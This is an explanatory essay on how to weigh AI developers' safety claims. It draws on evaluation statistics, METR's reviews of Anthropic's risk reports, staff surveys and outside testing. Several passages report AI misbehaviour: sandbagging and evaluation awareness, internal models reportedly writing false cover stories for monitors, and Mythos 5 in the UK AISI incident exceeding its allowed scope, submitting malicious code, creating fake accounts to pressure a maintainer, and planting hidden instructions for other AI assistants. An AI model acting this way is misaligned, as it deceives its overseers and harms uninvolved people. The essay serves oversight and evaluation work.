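| Claims that held | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None checked | 50% | 3% to 98% |
| 2 of 2 | 75% | 29% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 48% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 79% | 71% to 87% |

Two correct claims out of two give the same estimate as eight out of ten, but with a much wider interval. Few assessors will ever have 100 checked claims from one developer. The formula also assumes that the claims are independent, but ten scores from one system card aren't. The same team may have produced them all with the same software, so one bug could invalidate all ten.

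A worse problem is that the claims people check aren't chosen at random. ARC Prize faced a version of this problem when it tested o3 on its highest setting. The model returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed the other 63, to 93%, if it had solved them all. The model also tended to get the puzzles it answered quickly right, so ARC Prize warned that the 82% was unrepresentative and kept it off the leaderboard.

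The same calculation works for a company. If a system card makes 40 claims, and outsiders check 10 and find that 8 hold, then between 20% (8 of 40) and 95% (38 of 40) of all the claims are true. Outsiders tend to check claims that are easy to check, and staff presumably take most care over those, so the record looks too good. But outsiders also check claims that already seem suspicious, and journalists rarely report that a score was correct, which makes the record look too bad. Many rows in the sample ledger are there only because something went wrong, so it mostly makes records look too bad, and nobody should calculate a company's success rate from it.

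An assessor can judge a track record better by choosing claims before knowing how they turned out. One way is to number every claim in a company's last three system cards, draw ten at random and try to check them. Several will be impossible to check. That number is also worth recording, because it indicates what share of the company's claims can't be checked.

### Why a good record may not carry over

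A company can be excellent at reporting test scores and poor at judging safety, because the two jobs involve different people and methods. Forlini reports that even for test scores, different research teams at OpenAI are responsible for different measurements. Companies also get quick feedback on scores, since thousands of customers may notice within days if a coding score is wrong. If staff wrongly conclude that a model has no dangerous tendencies, they may discover the mistake through an accident or not at all. Anthropic wrote in September that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it found in these incidents.

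Another example is the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters, which affected about 50,000 people who rated the models' answers or held conversations with them through outside vendors. According to The Next Web, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. A perfect record on coding scores would not have helped an assessor suspect the gap. Keeping a separate tally for each type of claim is better, even though it leaves very few cases in the tallies that matter most.

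A track record also becomes less informative when a developer's incentives or staff change. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and OpenAI may follow in 2027. Competition can intensify, and careful staff can leave. One crude adjustment is to give claims from before such a change half their weight. Eight out of ten then counts as four out of five, the estimate drops from 75% to 71%, and the interval widens to 36–96%. One half is arbitrary, but it is usually better than giving old claims full weight.

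One training decision shows how this pressure works. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises meant to teach the model to accept failure rather than break rules. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It also says it will not accept this sort of compromise as it trains more powerful models. That promise belongs in the ledger, dated September 2026. Graders could check it against an account of what Anthropic does the next time a safer version is less pleasant to use.

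## Judging whether the developer was in a position to know

Anthropic's checks before it released Mythos 5 did not lead staff to expect how badly the model would later behave. Staff could therefore have described its alignment in good faith and still been wrong. So the assessor also has to ask what staff looked at and whether they would have noticed if the claim were false.

### Why "cannot" is harder to establish than "can"

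Suppose staff give a model 100 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% per attempt. At that rate, someone who made another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The 3% applies only to the prompts, tools and computing time that staff used. An attacker with better tools might succeed much more often, and no formula gives an upper limit on that rate.

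The tools a model is given can greatly change how well it performs. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra were 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. A developer that had run only the standard harness would have greatly understated the model's ability without being dishonest.

A model may also hold back on purpose. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Further training on a few good worked examples was often enough. A claim that a model can't do a task therefore deserves more weight if the developer trained a copy of the model to do it and the copy still failed. But this training needs good examples, which get harder to write as models overtake experts.

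Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on elicitation and another on deliberate underperformance in weapons-related tests. In sections like these, the assessor should check how many attempts the model got, what tools it had, whether staff had turned off its refusals, and whether they had trained it on the task.

Sometimes the test was thorough but staff ran it on a different model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 included a trial of planning for biological weapons that used Claude Opus 4, an older model. Participants had two days to draft a plan. Those with Claude scored 63% and those with only the internet scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5 against a threshold of 2.8. Anthropic labeled the substitution clearly, and it already protected both models with its stronger safeguards, so little depended on the newer model's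 score. Still, the trial can't show how much Opus 4.6 would help. Even for Opus 4, the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way, which puts the ratio anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, so staff couldn't be sure whether it was above or below the threshold.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness mostly weakens evidence of good behavior. Suppose a well-behaved model passes an honesty test 95% of the time. A badly behaved model passes 20% of the time when it thinks the situation is real, and always passes when it recognizes a test. The table shows how a pass should change the estimate of an assessor who starts with even odds that the model is well-behaved.

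| Share of tests the bad model recognizes | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the model is well behaved, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Half | 60% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.03 | 51% |

Developers have only a rough idea of which row they are in. The simplest method is to count how often a model writes that it might be in a test. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that this happened in about 13% of transcripts from its automated alignment tests. That is a minimum, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often.

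By February 2026 the problem had stopped one assessment. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, the outside tester Apollo Research found no flagrant misalignment in early testing, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

Models don't always behave better when they recognize that they're being tested. The newsletter onexerxes quotes researchers who found that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that a situation was contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes made such actions more common. A bad result in an obviously artificial test may therefore exaggerate how badly the model behaves in real use. A claim about a model's dispositions deserves more weight if the developer measured how often the model recognized the tests and reported how the results changed when it did.

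### Tests that have become too easy

Anthropic had two internal sets of AI research tasks that might have shown that Opus 4.6 could not do its researchers' jobs. On the first, the model reached or nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks. On the second, it scored 0.613. Anthropic had planned to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if a model scored below 0.6, a threshold the tests' designer had chosen by judgment. Because Opus 4.6 scored just above it, Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that equivalence, though the score does not prove that the model could do the job.

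The model solved about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a public test of software repair, so that test could still measure improvement, but repairing software is only part of research. Biology tests were limited too. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test where human experts averaged 22%, and Anthropic wrote that it now reports this test only to track the trend.

By August, Anthropic was saying that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Webull reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, but had become less confident in this assessment. The company deserves credit for admitting this, but the assessor should still lower the claim's grade.

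### Gaps in a search, and models as reviewers

Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed one. A developer can estimate how much a search misses by planting known examples in the records. If the search finds nine real incidents and 90 of 100 planted examples, it has probably missed about one other real incident. This works only if the planted examples resemble the real ones, and nobody can be sure they do when that kind of misbehavior has never been seen.

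In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the initial scan had flagged, far more than people could read. People can check a sample, but if they read 300 transcripts that Claude had cleared and found nothing wrong, up to about 1% of the cleared transcripts could still be bad, and 1% of 9.2 million is 92,000.

Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate the model and to analyze the results, sometimes under time pressure. The company disclosed this in the model's system card and warned that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure it. Even without sabotage, a model reviewing transcripts from a closely related model may share its blind spots, in which case a second pass by the same model adds little. A review by another company's model, or by people who choose transcripts at random, is better evidence.

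### The survey behind a "very low" risk

Anthropic's February claim that automated research posed a very low catastrophic risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. It reported that none of them thought it could. Their reasons were that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and didn't know enough about the organization to set priorities.

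These were sensible people to ask. They used the model in their own work, and Anthropic included infrastructure and general research staff so that enthusiasts would not dominate. But some had based their views partly on earlier versions of the model.

METR's May 2026 review shows how little the answers could establish. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, which is far from a very low risk, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely". METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

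At first, five of the 16 chose something other than the lowest option. Staff messaged those five, and Anthropic concluded they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. If some of the other 11 had misread the question too, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think anyone had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

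One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in how Anthropic presented its evidence. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one did not answer.

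The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR called these minor issues and thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but recommended more neutral wording.

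The small sample was also a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random and all had said no, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed. Larger surveys are possible. METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers from February to April 2026, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. But a larger sample only gives a better idea of what staff believe, and they could all be wrong in the same way.

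Even a perfect survey on this question would have left a gap in the argument because, as METR pointed out, AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the data while people chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast even though the answer to the survey question was still no.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Anthropic had privately shown METR unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

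So an assessor should grade the conclusion higher than the survey. The date also matters, because Anthropic first made the claim before there had been months of uneventful public use. The company was right in February, but it did not yet have enough evidence to be so sure.

### How well people judge their own speed

METR doubted the survey partly because of a trial it had published in July 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers and collected 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

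The 19% figure is now out of date because it concerns the tools of early 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Many programmers had refused to work without AI or had held back the tasks where it would help most, so the experiment missed some of AI's biggest benefits.

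The gap between how fast people felt and how fast they were still matters. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. If they overestimated as the programmers did, AI was speeding up research less than they thought, and the risk would be lower. But the survey's framing probably lowered their estimates. Nobody can say which bias was larger, so the assessor should widen the range of plausible values and leave the middle roughly where it was.

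A median of 100% in February does not necessarily conflict with the company's statement in August that its research was not yet moving twice as fast. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes the coding twice as fast, the programmer may well feel twice as productive, but the project still takes three-quarters of the original time, a speed-up of one-third.

### One company, several sources

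A company's documents about one test count as a single source, but its people can count as several because they know and want different things.

Google DeepMind gave two accounts of its own progress within about two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

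The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers the second account. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he also credited it with the faster launch schedule but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

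Both accounts could be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon, so Kavukcuoglu was describing a period that the October report could not cover. AI can also be a major factor in progress even if progress doesn't speed up. Suppose a lab used to improve its models by 10 points a year, but harder problems would have cut this to 7 without AI. If AI adds 3 points, it accounts for 30% of the year's progress while the pace stays the same.

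The assessor should prefer the report for the pace of progress up to October, because the company measured a trend and said what it had measured. Kavukcuoglu presumably knows more than anyone about what the lab has done since, but "major factor" is unquantified, and the interview was with the *Financial Times*, which many investors read. Google could settle much of the question by publishing the later models' scores on the same index.

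Disagreement between a company and its staff is harder to weigh. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

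OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the hardest safety work is still ahead, and that it may slow down or hold back. Neither company denied the sources' main claims in the statements Mills quotes. This supports the claims only weakly, since companies often avoid arguing with anonymous staff.

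Some parts of the story have better support than others. The companies plainly have stronger internal models, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written publicly in September that the pace of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The claim that "many" employees are worried has less support. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two workforces, some of the sources work elsewhere, and worried people are more likely to talk to a journalist.

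The sources' most important claim for an assessor is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In its August risk report, Anthropic relied heavily on its models being bad at this. But the report covered nothing after July 15, and the sources may have been describing newer models or OpenAI's. Their claim therefore does not show that Anthropic was wrong in August, but it is a good reason not to extend the August conclusion to models trained since.

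### What a dismissal does to candor

Staff can correct their company's claims only if they are willing to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

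The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

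Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company with dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and someone who sincerely cares about safety can still break them. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble.

The effect of the firings on candor depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the fired researchers' concern that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The researchers have an interest in saying so, but they also know these colleagues well.

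Suppose that before the dismissals, staff would have spoken out 60% of the time if there was a serious problem and 5% of the time if there wasn't. Suppose fear cuts these figures to 20% and 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of silence, in favor of no problem | 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.4 | 0.99 / 0.80 = 1.2 |
| Likelihood ratio of a complaint, in favor of a problem | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 0.20 / 0.01 = 20 |

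On these invented figures, silence from OpenAI's staff is far less reassuring than it was, while a complaint is stronger evidence because it takes more courage to make. Fear may also limit what an outside reviewer learns, if staff start to answer only the exact question they are asked.

### Rating the author, the executive and the anonymous employee

An assessor should rate the person behind a statement as well as the company, starting with what that person could have known first-hand.

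| Speaker | What they probably know | Usual weakness | Whose record to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a system card or risk report | How their own team ran its tests, and what went wrong | Relies on summaries of other teams' work | The company's record on that type of claim |
| Executive | Plans, budgets and unreleased models | Simplifies, often from memory, for an audience that includes investors | The executive's own earlier statements |
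| Anonymous employee | Depends on a job that readers usually can't identify | May be repeating colleagues | The journalist's and the outlet's |

Authors deserve the most trust on the tests they ran themselves. On HMRC's scale, the result of such a test gets a 2 because the author knows it first-hand. The same author's statement about another team's security controls gets a 3 if other evidence corroborates it and a 4 otherwise. Most documents don't show who wrote which part, so the assessor may have to ask.

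Executives are good sources on decisions they make themselves, such as whether to delay a release, but worse sources on measurements. If an executive's figure differs from the one in the company's report, the assessor should use the report's figure unless the executive can point to newer data.

An anonymous employee starts with an F (unknown) on NATO's reliability scale, not an E (unreliable). A careful journalist can partly make up for the missing track record by checking who the person is and describing what they saw. "A researcher who read the transcripts" is much more useful than "a source familiar with the matter". Several anonymous sources make a claim more credible only if they learned of it separately. Two dozen people could all have read the same internal message, and a second outlet reporting the same story may have spoken to the same people.

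## What outside testing confirms

A system card, a chief executive and an anonymous engineer may contradict each other, but their information all comes from inside the same company. An outside tester can provide a separate source, though how much that adds depends on what the tester did. Reports usually say that independent experts "tested" or "reviewed" a model, which could mean anything from repeating one exam to spending weeks with access to the company's internal systems.

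### Four kinds of outside work

A third-party tester is an outside organization that tests a developer's models or reviews the developer's evidence. Most of this work is one of four kinds, and each can confirm different claims.

| Outside work | Claims it can confirm | What it leaves on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the developer's test | A score on a released model | That the test measures something important |
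| Testing with the tester's own tasks | That a capability is present, or how the model behaves in the situations tried | That the model has no abilities or habits that the tasks failed to bring out |
| Reviewing the developer's argument | That the conclusion follows from the evidence | That the evidence is accurate and complete |
| Working inside the company | What staff did, which safeguards were on, how internal models perform | Whatever nobody showed the tester, or the tester had no time to examine |

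Re-running a test takes the fewest resources of these methods and is the best at catching exaggeration. But a tester who uses the developer's questions also repeats any faults in them. If the answers leaked into the model's training data, the developer's score and the tester's will match even though both are too high.

Testers who write their own tasks avoid this, because a company can't train a model on questions it has never seen. METR, for example, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can handle, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. It had already made these estimates for several Claude models when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about them, so it could compare Anthropic's account of the models' abilities with its own. But outside tests, like a developer's own, are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't.

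A reviewer can sometimes find a fault in an argument by reading it carefully, without testing the model. In 2025, Anthropic treated the fact that Claude Opus 4 was easy to trick with malicious instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that being easy to trick has almost nothing to do with ability. But a reviewer with only the text could not have discovered that Anthropic had misdescribed how it graded BenchCAD.

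Of the four, only working inside the company can confirm most claims about procedure. Someone with access to the settings could have found that Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, if they had thought to check.

### A result belongs to one version

A test of one model version does not by itself confirm anything about the next, because further training can add abilities, remove good behaviors or teach a model to recognize tests. The result applies to the later version only if someone shows that the two are alike in the ways that affect the result, which is a separate claim with its own grade.

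Anthropic made a claim of this kind in its early 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, arguing that the model was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR had private information about how the training had changed and its own measurements of both models. It thought the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behavior offered no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. A few months earlier, METR had accepted a similar argument that conclusions about Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1. It relied partly on unpublished details in both cases, so a reader of the public reports could not have made the same judgement.

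A company can change the filters or software around a model without changing the version number. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends that every audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and expire automatically when one of them materially changes. An assessor can do the same by writing the conditions beside the grade.

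### METR's marking scheme

METR marks each major claim in a risk report separately, and an assessor can borrow its scheme with very little adaptation. It has three parts:

| Mark | What the reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Is the evidence clearly explained, or could the company easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more? |
| Analytical rigor | Does the reasoning support the claim, and is the company's confidence justified? |
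| Agreement | Is the claim strongly supported, by this report or by other sources? |

For information and rigor, a claim gets "sufficient" if the reviewer found no problems or only minor ones. The middle mark, which METR called "non-critical" in 2025 and "significant issue(s)" in 2026, means at least one problem adds meaningful uncertainty but does not affect the report's key conclusion. The worst mark, "critical", means a problem is so severe that the reviewer significantly disagrees with the key conclusion. For agreement, METR has used "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain".

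The marks for information and rigor describe the company's document, but the phrase "or by other sources" means that the agreement mark reflects what the reviewer believes after considering all the evidence, including evidence the company never mentioned. A reviewer can therefore give "agree" to a badly argued claim.

Google's 2023 advertisement that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 on the MMLU exam shows how the marks can differ. An assessor using this scheme might mark the information "sufficient", because Google had published both models' scores under both methods. The rigor would be "critical", because the headline compared scores from different methods. Agreement would be "uncertain", because Gemini won when both models used one method and lost when both used the other. A single grade would have hidden that Google disclosed the numbers properly but compared them poorly.

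### Vouching for what the reviewer cannot see

Even a reviewer with good access depends on facts about training that only the company knows. METR often reads a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. This check is much less reliable if the company has trained the model, perhaps by accident, to leave such signs out of that reasoning.

METR uses an assurance checklist of facts that it asks the developer to confirm because its conclusions depend on them. It used one with OpenAI for its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

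Later that year, METR asked Anthropic to complete a similar list near the start of its first sabotage review. Anthropic did so, although METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked for more detail on several points:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early versions of the model, and what they did about it
- how the company had calculated the increase in effective computing power between models
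- how far training might have made the model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it

The answers to such questions are still developer claims, usually from a single source. They are better evidence than silence because a company can stay silent about a problem without lying. Suppose that system cards don't mention pressure on a model's written reasoning 95% of the time when there was none and 90% when there was some. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which would move an assessor from 50% to 51% confidence that there was no such pressure. Now suppose that, when asked directly, companies deny it 98% of the time when there was none and 20% when there was some. A denial then has a ratio of 4.9, which would raise the assessor's confidence from 50% to 83%.

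The 20% has to cover honest mistakes as well as lies, because whoever fills in the checklist may not know everything that happened in training. So the assessor should ask who supplied each answer and whether that person ran the training or heard about it from a colleague.

### Reviews of Anthropic's reports, 2025 to 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the longest public series of outside judgements on one company's risk arguments. METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but has become less satisfied with the reasons Anthropic gives for them.

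In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of actions that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees.

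METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on simple, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so the tests might not reveal it. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, and not enough to create a significant risk of sabotage.

An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems between the two versions. The fixes gave the public a better report, but an assessor should be careful about counting it toward Anthropic's track record, because it shows how well the company argues with a reviewer's help. A later report that nobody outside the company has reviewed may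 be closer in quality to Anthropic's draft of this one.

**March 2026.** For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, one from February 11 and one from March 3. Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but its marks had changed:

| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
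|---|---|---|
| Claims marked | 16 | 15 |
| Claims with a significant problem of rigor | 3 | 7 |
| Claims with a significant problem of information | 3 | 0 |
| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |

The comparison is rough because the two reports made somewhat different claims. It suggests that Anthropic explained its evidence more clearly while the evidence became less convincing, perhaps because it is harder to show that a more capable model is safe. The claim marked "uncertain" was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognize many of those tests as artificial. It also wanted better evidence of the limits of the model's abilities, which Anthropic had judged mainly from a small staff survey.

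METR wrote that it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. So its agreement with Anthropic's claim rested partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic first made it.

Anthropic's private answers affected METR's view in both directions. METR had worried that Anthropic's training might reward models for seeking power. Anthropic explained how it had scanned its training environments for this and admitted that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Its staff had done a basic check of that 4% by hand, and those environments seemed no worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

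Anthropic also disclosed faults in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the company had reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. An assessor should treat any such correction as evidence about the model and, separately, about the company's methods. In May, METR similarly accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's argument about automated research but found the evidence inadequate.

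In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. They described their review of the internal version as relatively lightweight, and they didn't have the interviews and extra data that earlier reviews had. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

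The reviewers were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should raise anyone's confidence. Suppose such a review would agree with "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is higher. Agreement is then about 1.4 times as likely when the risk is low, so it should raise an assessor's confidence that the risk is low from 80% to about 84%. The 70% is a guess, but the reviewers warned readers that the chance of missing a higher risk might not be small.

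**November 2026.** METR had far more information for the same report's section on automated research, because Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR could agree that the risk was low and still think the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is high.

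Alongside the review, METR studied the speed of Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant. Even when inside access establishes what a log contains or what staff did, the implications may remain unclear. Outside readers have less evidence to examine, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

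On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as last year. In August, the company had said that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Both statements can be true because they use different baselines. A company can double its pace in a year partly by hiring people and buying computers. If those alone made it 40% faster, AI would need to make it only about 43% faster for the total to double (1.4 × 1.43 ≈ 2).

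### Agreement is not endorsement

A company can accurately announce that METR agreed with all of these conclusions about risk. Someone who heard only that would probably think METR found the company's evidence convincing.

METR's agreement is a reason to believe that the risk was low at the time, but not a reason to trust Anthropic's next risk report. If a doctor using a broken thermometer says a patient has no fever, and a second doctor with a working one agrees, the patient probably has no fever, but the first doctor's next reading still shouldn't be trusted. METR's criticisms are a reason to read Anthropic's next report more skeptically.

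A reviewer's reasons for agreeing also matter, because some stop holding sooner than others. A conclusion that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm may fail as soon as a stronger model arrives, while one based on the model's good values might also hold for a more capable model with the same values. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published a month after the October review, reported that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. METR's main reason for agreeing in October was therefore becoming weaker and harder to check.

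An assessor who cites an outside review should record the conclusion the reviewer accepted, the evidence that persuaded them, and what they thought of the developer's own argument. If the reviewer's own tests persuaded them, those tests are the source to grade.

### What the UK institute found by accident

A government test of Mythos 5 unintentionally produced evidence about the model's dispositions. On July 28, 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving their research systems. They had been giving several models a cybersecurity challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off some safety filters.

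According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs. That leaves one such run among the 79 by other models.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate on this challenge could be from about 11% to 35%. It would be wrong to apply that rate to Mythos 5 in general, because all the runs used the same task under unusually permissive conditions. But one well-documented run is enough to confirm that the model sometimes does this. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's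 AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the problem to poor operational security and two alignment failures: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It notes that earlier system cards had described both alignment failures. Outside testing therefore confirmed a weakness that Anthropic had already disclosed, and showed that it was worse than the company had expected.

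AISI also tested whether Mythos 5 had thought the people it attacked were part of the exercise, which might have excused it. The model had called them "personas", which suggested that it had. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They started from the written summary that the model uses to keep track of a long task, and added evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

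With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with 16 additions, it kept attacking in every run the testers observed. They then added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 runs (12%). In practice, such an instruction would more often come from the user or operator than from the model's own summary, so the 12% rate may not apply to ordinary use.

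So an honest mistake about who was real does not explain the behavior well. The result also matters for reading alignment tests in system cards, because a model that correctly answers a question about harm may still do the harmful thing in the middle of a long task. A claim about how a model acts needs evidence from tasks in which it could act. Five of the six other models tested, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of these models, though, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

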